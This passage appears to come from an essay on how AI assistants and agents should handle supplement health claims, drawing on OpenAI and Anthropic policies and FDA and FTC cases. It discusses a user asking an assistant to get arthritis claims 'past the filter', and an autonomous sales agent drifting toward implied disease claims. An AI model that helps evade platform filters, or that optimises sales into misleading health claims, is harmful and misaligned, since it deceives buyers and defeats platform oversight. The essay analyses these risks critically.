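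Some rules may even discourage the more useful kind of help, which is telling a shop owner that her page breaks FDA's rule. OpenAI does not let companies offer tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review AI advice on an individual's legal obligations before that individual receives it. It exempts general explanations of the law, and business operations that don't advise or decide about a specific individual. It is unclear whether the review requirement would apply to a tool that tells the owner her page is unlawful. A cautious vendor might therefore stick to swapping phrases, which looks less like legal advice but is more likely to leave the owner with an unlawful page. A tool could reduce the problem by quoting FDA's criteria, pointing to the parts of the page that seem to meet them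 and leaving the legal conclusion to a professional.

### How developers want their models to behave

Usage policies restrict what people may do with a model. Separate documents, OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, guide how the model answers someone who pastes in two words.

The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists preventing serious harm "to users or others" as one of the company's goals, and the visitor with arthritis is one of those others. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company had already changed its approach to refusals in September 2025 by adopting "safe completion", in which a model gives whatever help it safely can and is open about the limits. The turmeric seller would then get an explanation and a lawful alternative instead of a bare refusal.

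According to OpenAI's announcement in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the company reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and transparent, respect human agency and show care. The first two conflict when a seller wants to keep an arthritis message that would harm buyers, and a list of values doesn't show how much weight each should get.

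Companies that build tools on these models can add their own instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company wants models to follow both the letter and the spirit of instructions that carry more authority than the user's. Suppose the maker of a copywriting app tells the model to write only lawful supplement claims, and a shop owner then asks it to keep the arthritis message in softer words. If the model agreed, it would break the spirit of the app maker's instruction, even if every word of the new copy were on an approved list.

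Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. It sets a very high standard of honesty for Claude's own assertions, but has Claude judge persuasive writing for a user mainly by the harm it could do. A turmeric advertisement written for a user is therefore not a lie by Claude, and the main concern is whether it could harm readers. The constitution also includes not deceiving third parties on a client's behalf among the standards of a good professional.

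When a request's purpose is unclear, the constitution suggests that the model imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and look for the response that would work best across all of them. If 1,000 shop owners pasted in "cures arthritis" and asked for a legal version, most would probably be trying to obey a rule they half understand, and a few would want to hide the claim. A milder phrase with a short warning would help the first group and give the others little they couldn't get from a free list. Anthropic also tells Claude to avoid needless caveats and lecturing, which is a good reason to keep the warning short.

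A model might not behave as its developer intends. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests OpenAI built to measure how well models follow its Model Spec. A good overall score would be weak evidence that a model handles supplement copy well, because a model can follow most of the Spec and still miss what a picture of a red knee implies. A developer could test this directly by having a model rewrite complete product pages, then asking readers what they think the product is for.

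### What sellers may advertise and sell through ChatGPT

OpenAI is much stricter about supplements on its own service than about what people write with its models. Its *Commerce policies* (2026), updated on 29 September, bar all supplements from its shopping features, including products marketed for "health-related effects". Rewording a claim makes no difference, so even "Hillfield Turmeric", with its modest claim and suitable trial, could not appear there.

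OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, allow approved US advertisers to promote certain health products, including dietary supplements, case by case. OpenAI generally prohibits healthcare advertising outside the United States. It also rejects unsupported treatment claims, unapproved medical products and health products that prey on "vulnerable conditions".

A separate clause on wellness claims bans advertisements for "supplements marketed with unsupported health claims outside major retail channels". OpenAI may permit supplements "widely sold through major retailers" if the advertiser makes no medical claims. Presumably OpenAI expects large retailers to screen their suppliers, but where a supplement is sold is only a rough guide to whether its claims are supported. A large chain can sell a supplement with a doubtful claim, as the customer who sued CVS over glucosamine alleged,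 while a careful small company may sell only through its own website.

The scope of OpenAI's review matters most for implied disease claims. OpenAI applies its standards to the copy, the images or video, and the landing page, and requires them to be consistent. An advertisement that read "supports joint comfort" could therefore fail because it linked to a page with Joan's testimonial. OpenAI does most of this review with language models and other automated classifiers, and passes some cases to people. The research on checkers suggests that such a system may miss an implied claim even when it has all the relevant material, but it still covers more than a tool that reads only the product description.

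OpenAI also controls where advertisements appear. It keeps them out of conversations about a sensitive health condition that affects the user, a relative or a close friend, but since April 2026 it has allowed them in some conversations about medical advice. It is unclear whether the exclusion covers someone who tells ChatGPT that her hands are too stiff to button a coat. She is also the reader most likely to take "joint comfort" to mean relief from arthritis.

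OpenAI will let a seller use ChatGPT to write supplement copy, may let the seller advertise the product, and won't let the seller list it for sale. These rules are consistent because a seller can use the copy anywhere, while OpenAI chooses what to promote and sell on its own service. But if ChatGPT writes a line, that doesn't mean OpenAI would accept it as an advertisement.

### Who answers in law

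The seller is responsible for the page no matter who wrote it, and neither FDA's test nor the FTC's has an exception for AI-written copy.

FDA has dealt with a similar excuse in manufacturing. It inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs, in late October 2025 and sent it a warning letter in April 2026. Purolea had used AI to write its product specifications, procedures and production records, according to *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026). The company had not carried out process validation, the testing that shows a manufacturing process reliably makes what it should. Purolea told FDA that it didn't know the law required this because its AI agent "never told" it, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI*.

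FDA did not accept that and told the company that anyone who uses AI to help create such documents "must review the AI generated documents" for accuracy and compliance. It treated the company's failure to review them as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes a drug company's quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications.

FDA's letter to Purolea is a limited guide to marketing. The regulation it cites on AI use covers drug manufacturing, and no equivalent rule requires a supplement company to have a quality unit approve its headlines. FDA also found disease-claim violations at Purolea, but its criticism of AI concerned the manufacturing documents. The factory had other problems, including insects in several areas, so the letter doesn't show that FDA would act over AI use alone.

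A shop owner could make the same excuse and truthfully tell FDA that the assistant never mentioned the product name or Joan's testimonial. That might show the owner meant no harm, but it wouldn't change what the page conveys. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer Eglovitch interviewed, thought the problem was that nobody at the company knew enough to notice when the AI was wrong, and did not think FDA objected to drafting with AI. A shop owner who asks for "a legal version" often doesn't know enough to notice either.

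It is less certain whether the maker of a writing tool can also be liable. In September 2024 the FTC brought a complaint against Rytr, whose AI writing service had a feature that could turn a few words from a user into a testimonial or review with details the user had never supplied. The FTC alleged that Rytr had given its subscribers the means to deceive shoppers, and that offering the feature was unfair because it would flood the market with fake reviews. The final order, in December 2024, barred the company from selling any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

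Two of the five commissioners dissented. One, Andrew Ferguson, argued that a tool with lawful uses does not become illegal because somebody might use it for fraud. He was chairman by the time the FTC set the order aside on 22 December 2025. The agency concluded that the complaint had not alleged facts amounting to a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. It had reviewed the case under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which required the FTC to re-examine earlier orders of this kind.

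The reversal protects toolmakers less than it may seem to. An FTC rule has prohibited fake reviews, including those written by AI, since October 2024, and the reversal did not change that. The FTC also still holds that supplying others with the means to deceive is itself deceptive. Six months after the reversal, it made that allegation against Amare over materials the company gave its sellers. Amare allegedly supplied particular misleading statements, while Rytr supplied software that could write true or false ones. A general assistant that suggests "supports joint comfort" is closer to Rytr. A vendor that advertised a tool for conveying disease claims to buyers while hiding them from regulators would be much closer to Amare.

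A vendor is also responsible for what it promises about its own product. The FTC announced a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", on the same day as the Rytr case. DoNotPay also offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address, and the FTC alleged that this didn't work. The company settled for $193,000. A vendor that promises "FDA-compliant" copy after reading one sentence should be able to show that the finished pages comply.

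### Five possible responses

An assistant can refuse, rewrite the sentence, rewrite it and add a warning, ask to see the whole page, or help change the message, and each option has a drawback for somebody.

| Response | Effect on the seller | Effect on the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Learns little and can get the phrase elsewhere | Continues to see "cures arthritis" until the seller does |
| Rewrite the sentence | Gets a quick answer and a page that may still be illegal | Sees a milder headline, perhaps with the same message |
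| Rewrite and warn | Also learns what else to check, but has to do it | Benefits if the seller acts on the warning |
| Ask for the whole page | Gets a proper review, but may lose patience and leave | Benefits if the seller stays and makes the changes |
| Change the message | Gets a page that is easier to defend, and probably sells less | Can tell what the product is for, but may miss one that would have helped |

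Refusing every request to reword a supplement claim would be a mistake, because many sellers are trying to comply with the rules. Asking to see the whole page every time would also burden these sellers, though less than a refusal. Someone editing a vitamin D label doesn't need that much scrutiny, and a shop owner who gets three questions instead of an answer may switch to another tool.

Rewriting the claim and adding a warning is a reasonable default when the assistant can't see the page, because it burdens the seller very little. But sellers may ignore the warning, much as shoppers ignore the DSHEA disclaimer. A warning that names the likely problem should work better than a general reminder to consult a lawyer.

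### One pasted sentence

The owner pastes in "cures arthritis" and asks for a version that complies with FDA's rules. The assistant could suggest "supports joint function", which is safer than "supports joint comfort" because FDA has accepted almost the same words. It could then add:

"This fixes only the headline. If the product name, pictures, reviews or studies on the page point to arthritis, the FDA can still treat the product as a drug. You also need evidence that the supplement helps people who don't have arthritis. Does anything else on the page mention arthritis?"

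The owner can answer the question at the end in a few seconds, and still has the warning if they don't reply. If they say the product is called "Arthrimeric", the name is a bigger problem than the headline, and the assistant can ask to see the rest of the page. If they say the page contains only an ingredient list and a photograph of the bottle, the new line may be fine as long as there is evidence for it.

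The owner asked for compliance, and a new headline alone may not achieve it. An assistant that left out the warning would therefore answer only part of the request. Some people will still find even this warning too much for a simple request.

### A full page with arthritis testimonials

If the owner uploads the whole "Arthrimeric" page and again asks only for a better headline, the assistant can no longer say it knew only two words, because it has now seen Joan's testimonial. It should explain that no headline can fix this page, identify what else implies a treatment, and offer to help change the message.

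The assistant also has to be careful with Joan's testimonial. Cutting it down to the part about her cane would still imply that the supplement treats a disease. Rewriting it to praise the flexibility of her knees would attribute to a real customer something she didn't say. A review from an invented customer would be fake, and both the FTC and Anthropic prohibit fake reviews. The owner can take the testimonial down or use a genuine review about something harmless, such as how easy the capsules are to swallow.

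If the owner still wants only the headline, the assistant should decline to write one for that page, because it would make a page the assistant has already identified as unlawful look more respectable. A list of the page's problems is also more useful to the owner than a new headline. This will annoy some owners, who may feel the assistant is overruling a business decision, but they can still publish what they like.

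### "Get it past the filter"

A different owner writes, "Keep it clear this is for arthritis but get it past the filter." The assistant doesn't have to guess the intent, because the owner has said that the message should stay and that a platform shouldn't notice it. Anthropic forbids this directly, because its rule covers other companies' guardrails. OpenAI bans circumventing its own safeguards but doesn't explicitly ban circumventing other companies' safeguards, so its rules on deceit and illicit activities would have to cover the request.

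The assistant should refuse to write that copy. It should also not list the words that trigger the filter or offer ten variants to try, since either would help the seller get the same claim past the filter. It can still explain that the platform is objecting to the disease claim and offer to write about what the capsules contain or any benefit the seller can prove in people without arthritis.

The owner may get the wording elsewhere, so the refusal may protect few buyers. But it removes one easy way to produce such copy in bulk, and it does little harm to honest sellers, because few would phrase a request this way.

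A similar request can be innocent. Someone selling a motion-sickness product may complain that a filter keeps rejecting the word "prevents", although FDA allows the claim. The assistant can help this seller find wording that the platform will accept for a lawful message. It might also suggest appealing the decision, since the platform's rules may be stricter than FDA's. The two sellers differ in whether their message is lawful, and the assistant can ask about that if it isn't clear.

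### A seller with a sound trial on joint pain

This seller has a good randomised trial and wants to tell people about it. The assistant should first ask who took part. If the participants had osteoarthritis, the result supports a claim that the law forbids on a supplement. If they were healthy adults with sore knees after long runs, a claim about discomfort after exercise would at least match the evidence, though FDA hasn't clearly accepted that wording.

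In the osteoarthritis case, "supports joint comfort" wouldn't match the trial either, so the assistant would do better to explain the lawful ways to use the result. The company could publish the trial in a journal for doctors and patients to read, or, if it can afford to, seek approval for the product as a drug. A health claim wouldn't fit, because health claims are about reducing the risk of a disease and the trial was about relief.

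DSHEA also has an exception for scientific literature, which lets a seller use a complete reprint of an article in connection with a sale without the article counting as labelling. The article must not be misleading or promote a particular manufacturer or brand. The seller must present it in a way that gives a balanced view of the science, keep it physically apart from the product in a shop and attach nothing to it. An article on a trial of the company's own branded extract could easily fail the condition about brands. It is also uncertain how the exception applies to a website with an order button, so that is a question for a lawyer.

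Caution does the most harm in this case, because some people with arthritis may miss a product that works. An assistant shouldn't tell the seller that an illegal claim makes the evidence worthless. It can help the seller write an accurate account of the trial for a journal or a regulator, but not for the product page.

### An agent that publishes and tests copy by itself

In the last case, the owner connects an AI agent to the shop and tells it to increase sales of the turmeric capsules while staying within FDA rules. The agent writes headlines, publishes them, measures what sells and repeats this without asking anyone. No single request looks suspicious, but an agent that checks only for forbidden words may well settle on a headline like the earlier one about fingers that move freely.

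According to its release notes, OpenAI told its models in September 2025 to act only within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user, and to limit and disclose side effects. An implied disease claim on a live page is a side effect that the owner would want to know about. Anthropic makes users responsible for ensuring that the agents they build or deploy comply with its policy, including what those agents do through connected systems. The owner therefore can't shift responsibility to the agent under either Anthropic's rules or FDA's.

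OpenAI also bans automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, including medicine, without human review. This rule probably doesn't cover a supplement headline, since its examples are mostly decisions about a particular person. A developer could state whether publishing health claims counts as a high-stakes action.

The notice to FDA makes it hard in practice to run such an agent unsupervised. A person has to certify the evidence for each new structure/function claim, so an agent that tried 40 claims a week would require about 170 certifications a month. Nobody could honestly sign them all without reading each claim and checking its evidence, so the owner would have to supervise the agent or break the rule.

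A safer arrangement would limit what the agent can change. A qualified person would approve a small set of claims that match the evidence, and the agent could test the order of those claims, the layout, the price and photographs of the bottle. Any new claim, customer story or picture of a body part would need approval first. The owner would also ask a sample of visitors what they think the capsules are for, and stop a version if the share who answer "arthritis" rises. This would slow the agent down and probably reduce sales.

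An agent that can open the whole site has an advantage over an assistant that sees a single sentence, because it can compare every new headline with the product name, the reviews and the old blog posts before it publishes anything. The owner should make that comparison part of the agent's task. Otherwise, an agent told to stay within FDA's rules may only search for banned words. The agent's records, like a saved request to an assistant, could become evidence against the owner, for example if they showed that the agent chose a headline about stiff fingers because it sold well to people who had searched for arthritis.
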